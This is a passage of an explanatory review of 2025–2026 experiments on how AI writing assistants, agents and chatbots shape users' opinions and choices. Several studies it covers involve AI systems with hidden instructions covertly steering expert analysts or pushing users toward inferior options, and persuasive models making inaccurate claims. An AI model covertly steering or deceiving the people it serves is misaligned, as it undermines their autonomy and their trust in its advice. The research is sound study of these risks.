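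These results do not show that warnings are useless. If the team split participants evenly among four groups (writing alone, no warning, warned beforehand and told afterward), each group had about 270 people. Comparing two groups of that size reliably detects differences of about 0.24 standard deviations or more. The earlier opinion ratings will have made the test somewhat more sensitive, but it could still have missed a warning that reduced the shift by a quarter. The wording may also matter. Science News likens the warning to ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes. Writers can't tell from such a notice which way to correct. Williams-Ceci suspects that warnings may have to appear beside the biased suggestions, as people read them.

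### Why writers' views shift

Paid participants may have accepted suggestions to finish sooner, which seems to explain part of the change in the posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the posts of people who took less than 160 seconds differed from the control group's by 0.38, compared with 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. But the smaller difference is still an effect size (d) of 0.34, and convenience can't explain why people later gave different answers in a survey that offered no suggestions. It also can't explain why views shifted in the standardized-testing experiment even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted no suggested words.

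Those people chose not to accept anything, so comparing them with the whole control group is no longer randomized. But the bias probably understates any effect. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less from it, so those who accept nothing are likely to start out farther from its position than the average participant.

People may be persuaded just by reading the arguments, whether or not they write with the assistant. The fixed list was meant to test this, and its weaker effect suggests that reading is not the whole explanation. But participants may have read less of the list than of the suggestions. They saw the list once, before they began writing, and could skim it. A suggestion appears at the cursor, where the writer is already looking, and continues her sentence. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees said that the suggestions "just throw themselves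 at me." An eye tracker could show whether participants read more of the suggestions.

Jakesch and colleagues offer another reason to doubt that writers were persuaded by the assistant's arguments. The posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should have shifted them gradually. This is weak evidence about anyone's views, because the first sentence could already contain suggested text.

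Writing may change the writer's mind, which psychologists call self-persuasion. In the classic experiments, people who write an essay for a position they oppose become more favorable to it. The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable about having argued against their own view and change the view to relieve the discomfort. The discomfort should be greater for people who felt free to refuse. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* tested this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Those who wrote an essay against their own view had different attitudes afterward from those who wrote a neutral one. But students who had a choice about arguing for a tuition increase changed no more than students who were told to do it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held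 Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*.

Writing a one-sided text can apparently shift views without any AI, although it is unclear why. Besides dissonance, Williams-Ceci mentions two possible explanations: people may infer what they think from what they have written, or one side's arguments may come to mind more easily afterward. Bhat and colleagues suggest that writers persuade themselves more readily because they feel in control of the text. The replication is some evidence against this, since freedom of choice made no detectable difference there.

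People who accepted none of the suggestions still shifted their views. Self-persuasion can explain this only if the suggestions changed what they wrote in their own words. A cleaner experiment would show two groups the same suggestions at the same pace while one group wrote about the issue and the other wrote about something unrelated. If both groups shifted equally, writing about the issue would not be necessary for the shift. A third group could write a one-sided essay without an assistant, to measure the effect of self-persuasion alone.

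Writers may also mistake the suggestions for public opinion. Autocomplete has traditionally offered the words most likely to come next, so a writer could reasonably take a repeated suggestion for what people usually say and move toward that perceived majority view. Jakesch and colleagues discuss a related pressure, the wish to go along with an assistant that seems expert, and 84 percent of participants whose views it supported called it knowledgeable. They didn't ask participants what they thought most people believed. The failed warnings are indirect evidence against the public opinion explanation, because someone who knows that an assistant is biased has little reason to treat its suggestions as a sample of opinion. A more direct test would ask writers to estimate, for example, what share of Americans supports the death penalty.

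### What readers make of the result

In all these experiments, the researchers chose which side the assistant took. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) instead studied ordinary assistants that were supposed to express the writer's own opinion. In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with each of three political propositions, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph from one of these three inputs, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

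Writers edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, and in 63 percent of cases they preferred the AI version to their own. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better. Yet 10,017 readers, who were not told about the AI, rated writers with AI help as more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8), and their paragraphs as more informative (by 23.4).

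Writers generally said that they would not want an AI to make them seem more extreme, but telling them that it tends to do so didn't change how often they edited or preferred its text. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce the effect either. The team also generated several paragraphs and used a trained model to pick the one that best matched the writer's predicted position. This removed about 55 percent of the added extremity, but writers then preferred the AI version in 49 percent of cases, compared with 59 percent without the intervention.

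In an experiment reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70 percent more essays that stayed neutral on the question. This result and that of Röttger and colleagues may be compatible, though they seem opposed. Röttger and colleagues gave the model a position to express, and it expressed that position more forcefully. A writer who gives the model the question but not her own view may get an essay that avoids taking sides.

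In their fifth study, Röttger and colleagues tested whether AI-assisted paragraphs persuade readers more than human ones. Each of 7,996 readers rated five propositions from 0 to 100 before and after reading a paragraph for each. One paragraph was about an irrelevant topic, such as coral reefs. The other four came from pairs in which the same person had written one paragraph and approved an AI version of the other. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points farther toward the writer's side than human paragraphs did.

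This advantage depended on how much the AI had changed readers' impressions. It was 2.87 points in the pairs with the greatest change, and there was no significant difference in the pairs with the least (p = .88). The measure of change averages 20 ratings, including clarity, knowledge, several emotions and political position, so a paragraph could score high because the AI had made it much clearer without changing the opinion. The result therefore doesn't show that AI persuades by exaggerating the writer's opinion.

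The quality of the writer's own paragraph could also explain the pattern. The AI changed impressions most where the human writing was weak. For example, it raised apparent confidence by 18.3 points for writers who had seemed among the least confident, but by only 2.6 points for those who had seemed among the most confident. The pairs with the greatest change therefore probably contain many poor human paragraphs, which would be easy to improve on. To find out whether exaggeration itself persuades, researchers could test several versions of one paragraph that differ only in how extreme the opinion is.

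The 1.41-point figure also probably overstates the effect of everyday editing. The team used only the 200 most changed and 200 least changed pairs, and in all of them the AI had worked from bullet points. When writers in the main study gave the AI a full paragraph to improve or rewrite, it changed readers' impressions by about half as much.

### When the lean is nobody's choice

Writing assistants could shift the overall balance of expressed opinion if they pushed everyone's writing in the same direction, rather than strengthening each writer's own case, where the effects would partly cancel out if supporters and opponents used them equally. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested for this by asking nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving their meaning. Software then scored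 each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). Every model shifted posts in a consistent direction on at least some topics, such as toward gun control and against atheism.

Some of these effects seem to reflect general positivity more than partisanship. Google's Gemma model made posts more favorable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and readers in Röttger and colleagues' study found AI-assisted writers more optimistic. But when the question is whether to adopt a proposal, positivity helps the side in favor.

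Tsirtsis and colleagues also modeled what happens when people keep reading each other's edited posts. In their model, each person repeatedly updates her opinion:

new opinion = s × original opinion + (1 − s) × average of her contacts' edited posts

Here s is her stubbornness, the weight she gives to her initial opinion. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, and the AI moves every post a tenth of the way toward 0.8, so a 0.5 becomes a 0.53. If s is 0.2, opinions settle at about 0.59, a shift almost three times as large as the AI's first edit. If s is 0.5, they settle at about 0.53, so the network doesn't amplify the edit. Whether small biases in writing assistants add up to large changes in public opinion therefore depends heavily on how firmly people hold their original views.

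## AI advice to experts and to people who could say they do not know

The writing assistants influenced ordinary adults, most of whom presumably had no special knowledge of fracking or standardized testing. Experts might be harder to influence because they have their own habits and have to defend the result. People who know little about a subject can protect themselves by saying "I don't know." Experiments published in 2026 tested both safeguards and found that neither worked well.

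### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

People generally expect experts who delegate a task to AI to stay in charge of the important choices, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this assumption on 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what a program or treatment caused. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes the trial, in which each specialist spent about an hour on an analysis with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code and discusses the work with its user.

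The analysis was for a fictional farming cooperative, Greenfields, that subsidized an advisory service for its members. Participants had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to all farms or ending it. The board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 percent, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. Farms had joined voluntarily, so participants had to allow for the possibility that those that joined were already more productive.

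The work involved five decisions on which competent analysts could disagree. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, gives the two options for each:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison method | Compare productivity levels, adjusting for differences between farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
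| Farms to assess | The full membership | Only enrolled farms |
| Weighting | Larger producers count for more | Every farm counts equally |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

One decision was how to measure productivity. If the advisers get farms to use more fertilizer, the harvest per hectare rises, but so does spending, and the harvest per dollar may not change. An analyst who sees land as the scarce resource would choose yield per hectare, and one who cares more about what farmers earn would choose yield per cost. For each analyst, a coin flip decided which measure the agent would favor, and the agent had hidden instructions to argue for it. The instructions also required it to stay honest, not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade-press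 report. Separate coin flips decided which option the agent favored in the other four decisions.

If every agent had recommended yield per hectare and most analysts had used it, nobody could tell whether the analysts had followed the agent or would have chosen that measure anyway. Experiments on advice often avoid this problem by giving people wrong answers and counting how many accept them, but neither measure here is wrong. This experiment doesn't need a correct answer because a coin flip set each agent's lean. If many more people chose yield per hectare when their agent favored it than when their agent opposed it, the lean is the likely cause.

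On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent favored 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Herdağdelen and colleagues express the same result as an effect of 72 percentage points. For example, if 86 percent choose yield per hectare when the agent favors it and 14 percent do when the agent opposes it, the difference is 72 points.

The 72 better measures how many decisions the agent changed, because some analysts would have agreed with it anyway. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, its lean determined the choice in about 72 of every 100 decisions. In the other 28, the analyst would have picked the same option whichever side the agent took, and in half of those the agent happened to favor that option.

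### Analysts who had already taken a side

KIberblick reports that on 77 percent of decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant took a position. Many participants probably had no view of their own at that point. On 39 percent of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

People who have already committed to an option are harder to persuade. When the agent disagreed with a participant's stated choice, the participant switched 60 percent of the time. Disagreement made switching 53 percentage points more likely than agreement did (p < .001), which implies that only about 7 percent switched when the agent agreed with them. Participants decided when to speak up, but the comparison is still fair because the coin flip determined whether the agent would agree. However, the 50 participants made only about 200 analytical decisions, and if the agent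 spoke first on 77 percent, fewer than 50 would have begun with a participant's own view, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than 53 points.

### How the leans reached the recommendation

The agent's lean had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = .069). The trial could easily have missed a real effect of 17 points, because each person made only one recommendation and a simple comparison of two groups of 25 has a margin of error of about 27 points in either direction. The result therefore doesn't show that experts resist the agent's influence when it matters most. Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the lean led people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. That effect was 23 points, also not significant (p = .110).

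By the time participants made their recommendation, the agent had already influenced the analysis behind it. If the service raises yield per hectare by 5 percent but yield per cost by only 2 percent, an analyst whose agent argued for yield per hectare has an estimate above the board's threshold and a good reason to recommend a rollout. If the agent then argues for discontinuing the service, its argument contradicts the analyst's own estimate. That argument may change little because the choice of measure an hour earlier has almost determined the recommendation.

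The leans on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, without any information about the analysts themselves. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. This was an exploratory analysis of a small sample, and the prediction needs to be tested on new analysts. But the explanation is plausible, since a fixed threshold can turn a modest difference between two estimates into opposite recommendations.

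### Persuaded, or just going along

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along." Going along was convenient because the agent was writing the code, and an analyst who wanted the other option had to say so and perhaps think of a reason. Participants may also have been indifferent. If both measures of productivity seemed fine to them, they had little reason to reject the one already proposed.

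Indifference would help explain why the effect is so much larger than the effects of search summaries or persuasive messages on opinions. A person with no preference between two options can switch after a very slight push, so the 72-point effect doesn't mean that analysts became strongly convinced of anything.

Indifference is a weaker explanation for the switching, because those participants had expressed a preference. Some may have held it loosely, though, or assumed that the agent had noticed something in the data that they had missed. Most people repeated the agent's arguments afterward, but they could have done so either because the arguments had convinced them or because they had gone along and then needed a reason. To find out which, researchers could ask participants to analyze a similar program a month later without an agent. Those whom the agent had persuaded to use yield per cost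 should use it again, while those who had gone along might go back to their usual measure.

For the cooperative, the recommendation is the same either way. Analysts' indifference can also do harm when many of them use the same agent. KIberblick reports that when the agent had no assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of test runs. If a board commissions three analyses to be safe, and all three analysts let the same agent decide whatever they don't feel strongly about, the board may get much the same analysis three times. According to 凤凰网, Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of such a false consensus.

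It is unclear how well the results apply outside the trial. The trial's agents had hidden instructions to advocate one option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. An ordinary agent without such instructions would still tend to suggest the same option each time, but it might argue less insistently or present both sides. The trial did not measure how often people follow suggestions from such an agent.

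The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and slightly under a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. An agricultural economist with 20 years of experience with yield measures might be influenced less. 凤凰网 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably change how much the AI advice influenced participants. But with 50 people, the trial could have detected only very large differences of this kind, so it doesn't show that experience makes no difference.

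Anthropic also has an interest in the results because it sells the agent. A company would find it awkward to report that its product sways experts without their noticing, so wishful thinking is less likely to have produced the main finding. But the finding also makes the product look powerful and the company look candid. The team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, but it is a reason for more caution about the weaker results. Independent researchers could repeat the trial with agents from several companies.

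Anthropic's interest matters more for a comparison that favors the agent. According to 凤凰网, 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it, and the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The coin flips decided which side an agent took, not who had an agent. Unless that was also decided at random, the people who worked without AI may have been less skilled or less motivated, and these figures can't show how much the agent improved the work.

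### Where expertise helps

In a different task, expertise did seem to make people more careful. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent for a data-science hiring test from a major American company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinized the agent's output, and so finished less of it.

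The sample of twenty people was small, and having to think aloud may have made all of them more careful than usual. Still, this result is compatible with Anthropic's, because an invalid solution contains a mistake that an expert can find, whereas an analysis based on yield per hectare may contain no mistake and so pass even a careful check of the code. To notice the agent's influence, a reviewer would have to ask what other analyses were possible and how they would have changed the answer.

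Experts don't always catch errors either. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professional readers of mammograms worked with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. Their skill evidently did not protect them, but six people are too few to show that skill makes automated advice more dangerous in general.

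### Whether people notice the influence

Participants in Anthropic's trial remembered most of their decisions accurately. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. In addition, 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to KIberblick, nobody suspected that the agent's positions had been assigned, and people who always followed the agent's lean were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

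The 15 percent figure is weaker evidence of unawareness than it looks. If a colleague asked why you used yield per hectare, you would naturally give a reason, such as the shortage of land. You would probably not add that you first heard the reason from software, even if you remembered that you had. Analysts who don't mention the agent may be hiding its role, may have forgotten it, or may just be answering the question.

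The ownership ratings measure the agent's role more directly, but they are about the recommendation, where its final argument had the least detectable effect. A participant who resisted that argument could reasonably feel that the recommendation was her own, overlooking the agent's influence on the measure, the method and the choice of farms. A better test would be to ask participants, for each decision, how likely they would have been to choose the same option if the agent had argued for the other one. The coin flips show what the average answer should be. If participants followed the agent's lean 86 percent of the time in both directions, about 28 percent of their decisions would have stayed the same, so an average guess of 80 percent would show that they greatly underestimated the agent's influence.

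People also overlook influence when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave real estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, but the listed prices affected their judgments as much as they affected undergraduates' judgments. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighborhood and their own judgment. Experience may have given the agents more ways to explain their answers without making them less open to influence.

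Neither option in the farm analysis was clearly worse, so following the agent did no obvious harm. Sabour, Liu and colleagues studied advice that did lead people toward worse choices. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarizes their experiment, in which 233 participants faced everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one option that the researchers had designed to be best and three inferior ones. Participants rated the options, consulted an AI advisor and rated them again. One advisor was neutral, another had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and a third had the same aim and a set of established influence tactics.

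The two advisors with a hidden aim raised the odds that people would prefer the inferior option roughly fivefold to eightfold, a shift of up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Most people still called these advisors helpful. For financial decisions, 87 percent called one helpful and 79 percent the other, compared with 97.5 percent for the neutral advisor, so some participants seem to have noticed that something was wrong. For emotional decisions, people called one of the two helpful almost as often as the neutral advisor (86.5 percent, compared with 87.2). Bad advice about a friend is probably harder to recognize than a bad subscription because the disadvantages are less concrete.

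"Helpful" is also ambiguous. An advisor can explain four fitness trackers clearly but steer the buyer to the wrong one, and the buyer would be right to say the explanation helped. Even so, the ratings show that user satisfaction is poor evidence of good advice. A company that judges its chatbot by asking customers whether it was helpful could miss most of the harm.

### When people could say "I don't know"

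Advice can also influence whether people answer at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* or the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. People could always decline to answer.

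The researchers chose details that few people write about online, so that a language model would be likely to make something up. They used Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. Several stronger models were frequently right on all but the hardest question, so the experiments don't measure how accurate AI advice generally is. Because the advice was almost always wrong, a fall in "I don't know" answers would not mean that people had sensibly followed good advice and now knew the answer.

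In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6 percent. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the team repeated the experiment with wrong answers that the model had produced earlier. This time, people declined 44 percent of the questions without AI and 3 percent with it.

The other three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the second and third, a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question. The third also showed the AI's answer automatically. The table gives the percentage of questions that people declined and the percentage that they answered correctly.

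| Advice and stakes | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, no money | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| On request, money | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| On request, no money (repeat) | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| On request, money and reminders | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| Automatic, no money | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| Automatic, money and reminders | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

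People with AI advice answered far fewer questions correctly than people without it. Replacing "I don't know" with a wrong answer would not reduce the number of correct answers, so the advice must also have led some people to give up correct answers that they knew or could have guessed.

People usually hold on to their own answers more firmly than participants did in the film experiments. Researchers often measure the influence of advice as the share of the gap between a person's first answer and the adviser's suggestion that the person then closes. If an investor plans to put 40 percent of her savings in shares, her adviser suggests 70 percent, and she settles on 50, she has moved a third of the way. Marcoccia and colleagues note that about a third is typical, because people tend to give their own first judgment more weight than they should. Many participants in the film experiments may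 have had no first judgment to protect.

Showing the answer automatically made little further difference, probably because people who could ask for advice nearly always did. In the repeat without money, they asked for advice on an average of about 5.3 of the six questions. What Marcoccia and colleagues call "mere access" to AI therefore mostly meant reading an AI's answer. The automatic version is closer to a search page with an AI overview, where the answer appears before readers have decided whether they need one.

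### What the incentives changed

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline to answer more often, but that AI advice would weaken this effect. The prediction failed in all three experiments. In the version with advice on request and reminders, money raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it, but the difference between these increases was not significant. Money also made people ask for advice less often (on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3) and answer more accurately when they had AI. When the advice appeared automatically, money doubled accuracy from 7 to 14 percent, so people must have rejected some of the answers they were shown.

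The incentives still fell far short of undoing the effect of the advice. A correct answer earned as much as a wrong one cost, so answering made money on average only when a person was more than 50 percent likely to be right. In the version with advice on request and reminders, people without AI were right on 27 percent of questions and wrong on 32 percent, for an average loss of about 3 cents over six questions. People with AI were right on 16 percent and wrong on 76 percent, for an average loss of about 36 cents, equal to most of the 30 pence they earned for taking part.

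People who answered with AI advice may have been making a reasonable bet from their own point of view. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people without AI averaged 30 out of 100 when no money was at stake, and people with AI averaged 76. With money at stake, the averages were 38 and 74. Someone who is 74 percent sure should answer under this payment rule. Their mistake was trusting the advice so much, and they had no indication in the experiment that it was usually wrong.

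Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people with AI advice say "I don't know" far less often because a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which they decide that they know enough. But the threshold may have stayed the same while people's confidence rose above it. To find out, researchers could compare people who are equally confident, such as those who are 40 percent sure. If those with AI decline to answer less often than those without it, the threshold has moved. If both groups decline equally often, the advice has only made people more confident. Training people to recognize a model's weak spots might correct excess confidence but not a lowered threshold.

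Some of the fall may also reflect effort. The researchers counted blank answers and random typing as declining, along with explicit statements such as "I don't know." A bored participant with no idea about a turtle's color might leave the box empty but copy an answer when the AI supplied one, without becoming any less willing to admit ignorance. It would help to know how many of the declined answers were blank. The researchers also suspect that asking for confidence ratings encouraged guessing. People without AI declined only 17 percent of questions in the experiment that asked for ratings, compared with 32 to 44 percent in the other experiments without money.

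Correct advice would probably also reduce "I don't know" answers, since participants could not tell from the screen whether the model was right. That reduction would be an improvement, because people who did not know the answer would now give the correct one. The danger is greatest when people have learned to rely on a model that is usually right but gives its rare wrong answers just as fluently. Marcoccia and colleagues have not tested that case.

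## Conversations with a chatbot that takes a side

The AI in the film experiments gave people a single answer, but in a conversation people can object and get a reply. Suppose the mother from the school-board example tells a chatbot that her son needs his phone to reach her after practice. The chatbot can reply that a TikTok ban wouldn't stop him from calling. A paragraph above the search results can address only the objections that its writer, human or machine, included. Conversations also tend to contain more information than a paragraph, and they let researchers measure behavioral engagement by counting words and turns (a turn is one message from the person and one reply).

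### What conversation adds to a written message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of chatbot conversations with static messages. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, language models argued for one side of a political issue, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Some people read a 200-word message by the model instead of talking to it. Conversations with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points farther than its messages did, and conversations with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points farther. Those differences are 41 and 52 percent of the messages' effect, so the messages alone must have moved people about 7 points, roughly two-thirds as far as the conversations did.

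The extra 3 points or so may come from people reading more, rather than from replies to their own reasons. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, so people probably read much more than 200 words. Giving the models information about each person, such as their initial view and reasons for it, added only 0.4 points. But even a model without this information could respond to whatever the person typed, so the 0.4 points don't measure the effect of the replies. A better test would have some people read the transcript of somebody else's conversation, which would be just as long but answer another person's objections.

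The team also tested what makes a model more persuasive. Telling it to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Facts also worked better than storytelling or appeals to moral values. For models with openly available weights, using a second model trained to predict persuasion to choose each reply added 2.3 points. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points.

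Several of these gains came with less accurate claims. Overall, 81 percent of the models' factual claims were accurate, but one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent when the team told it to focus on information. The false claims may be a by-product of asking for so many facts, rather than the reason people were persuaded. One model was no more persuasive when the team told it to make information up, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

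### Debate champions and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four more experiments, which tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI. In total, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. The first three experiments were about ten British policy proposals. The researchers randomly matched each person with an AI arguing for the proposal, a human doing the same, or, in the control group, an AI that chatted about something nonpolitical. They did not tell people whether their partner was human. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

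The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically had about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved people, relative to the control group, and how many more points the AI moved them.

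| Persuaders | Number | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's own effect was therefore about 13 points, although most of it had faded months later. The table pools the AI's results from all three experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points. This comparison is fairer because participants were randomly assigned within each experiment.

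In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practice against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, still 4.1 points below the AI's, and the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

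### How much of the lead is typing speed

Debaters wrote an average of 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for the other person's message. The researchers therefore tested a version of the AI that wrote replies of about the same length as a debater's and took about as long. This version was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI and did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

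The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation and the coached debaters about 280, calculated as words per reply times turns. The AI wrote nearly seven times as much and had about 1.4 times the effect. Factual claims also had diminishing returns. The slowed-down AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and moved people by nearly 10 points. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and moved them by about 4 points more.

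Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains the AI's lead. The average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect among 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. In a model that included the number of claims, whether the persuader was an AI made no detectable difference. But the slowed-down AI differed in length, speed and number of claims at the same time. People may also have found it harder to think of objections when a long reply appeared almost immediately. Testing one AI that sends long messages slowly and another that sends short ones immediately would help separate these explanations.

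Hearing more claims doesn't necessarily make people better informed. Those who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

### Donations and signatures

The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. After chatting with an AI or one of 18 canvassers, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with the control group, people gave 21 pence more after chatting with the AI and 7 pence more after chatting with a canvasser. The ratio in the abstract, which has the AI more than three times as effective, is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers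 also had to type, though they normally make their case by talking, and giving away part of a bonus people had just received is easier than committing to a monthly direct debit.

Changing people's views and getting them to act seem to require different conversations. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), talking with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures (16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies).

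The paper reports no correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signing. This is weak evidence because the two experiments compared only 15 and eight versions of the conversation, and both results are compatible with a correlation of 0.5. It is more informative that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures increased mostly among those who did. For example, a mother who already favors a TikTok ban might sign after talking to a chatbot even though her view hasn't changed.

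### Influence without an instruction to persuade

All these models had instructions to persuade. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether opinions also move without such instructions. In the study, 616 people in Britain rated whether feminism has gone too far, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). A control group then recorded their views aloud, while everyone else spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. For some, the model had no assigned position. For others, it was told to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, or that it had gone too far, but was not told to change anyone's mind. The table shows the shift relative to the control group, where negative numbers mean movement toward "not far enough."

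| Position assigned to the model | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Not far enough | −0.96 |
| None | −0.37 |
| Too far | +0.38 |

All three shifts are significant. The model with no assigned position moved people toward "not far enough," which suggests that its ordinary answers lean that way. Frantzi and colleagues also conclude that the model was more persuasive when its assigned position matched this lean. But if we compare with the group whose model had no assigned position, instead of the control group, the instructions moved people by 0.59 points toward "not far enough" and 0.75 toward "too far." By this measure, the model's usual lean accounts for the imbalance, and the instruction to argue "too far" was at least as effective as the opposite one.

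That is surprising, because the "too far" conversations look worse in the transcripts. The model changed the subject in 55 percent of them. It addressed the stated reasons of only about a quarter of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 83 percent when it argued "not far enough." Perhaps replying to people's own reasons matters less than it seems, or perhaps the estimates are too rough to show the harm from evasion. The result also comes from one model and one topic, and people may hesitate to voice one of the positions on that topic.

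A chatbot may influence people's decisions without taking a position. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people discussed American defense spending with either a neutral chatbot or one that framed the subject in terms of particular values. The framing alone changed people's budget choices.

### When the model gives way

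People can also influence the model. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 Americans to each consider one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track children by GPS. A chatbot built on GPT-4o argued against participants' views for at least ten minutes, and had personal details about a third of the participants. The control group instead read a statement against their view and could search the web.

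On a five-point scale, people's ratings changed by an average of 0.75 points after the statement, 0.87 after the standard chatbot and 0.93 after the personalized one. The differences between the three were not significant. The team also had the model rate the topic in light of the conversation, and its rating moved by 1.19 points in the standard version and 1.48 in the personalized one, mostly toward the person's view. This change shows that the model's text had drifted toward the user, although its rating is not an opinion in the human sense.

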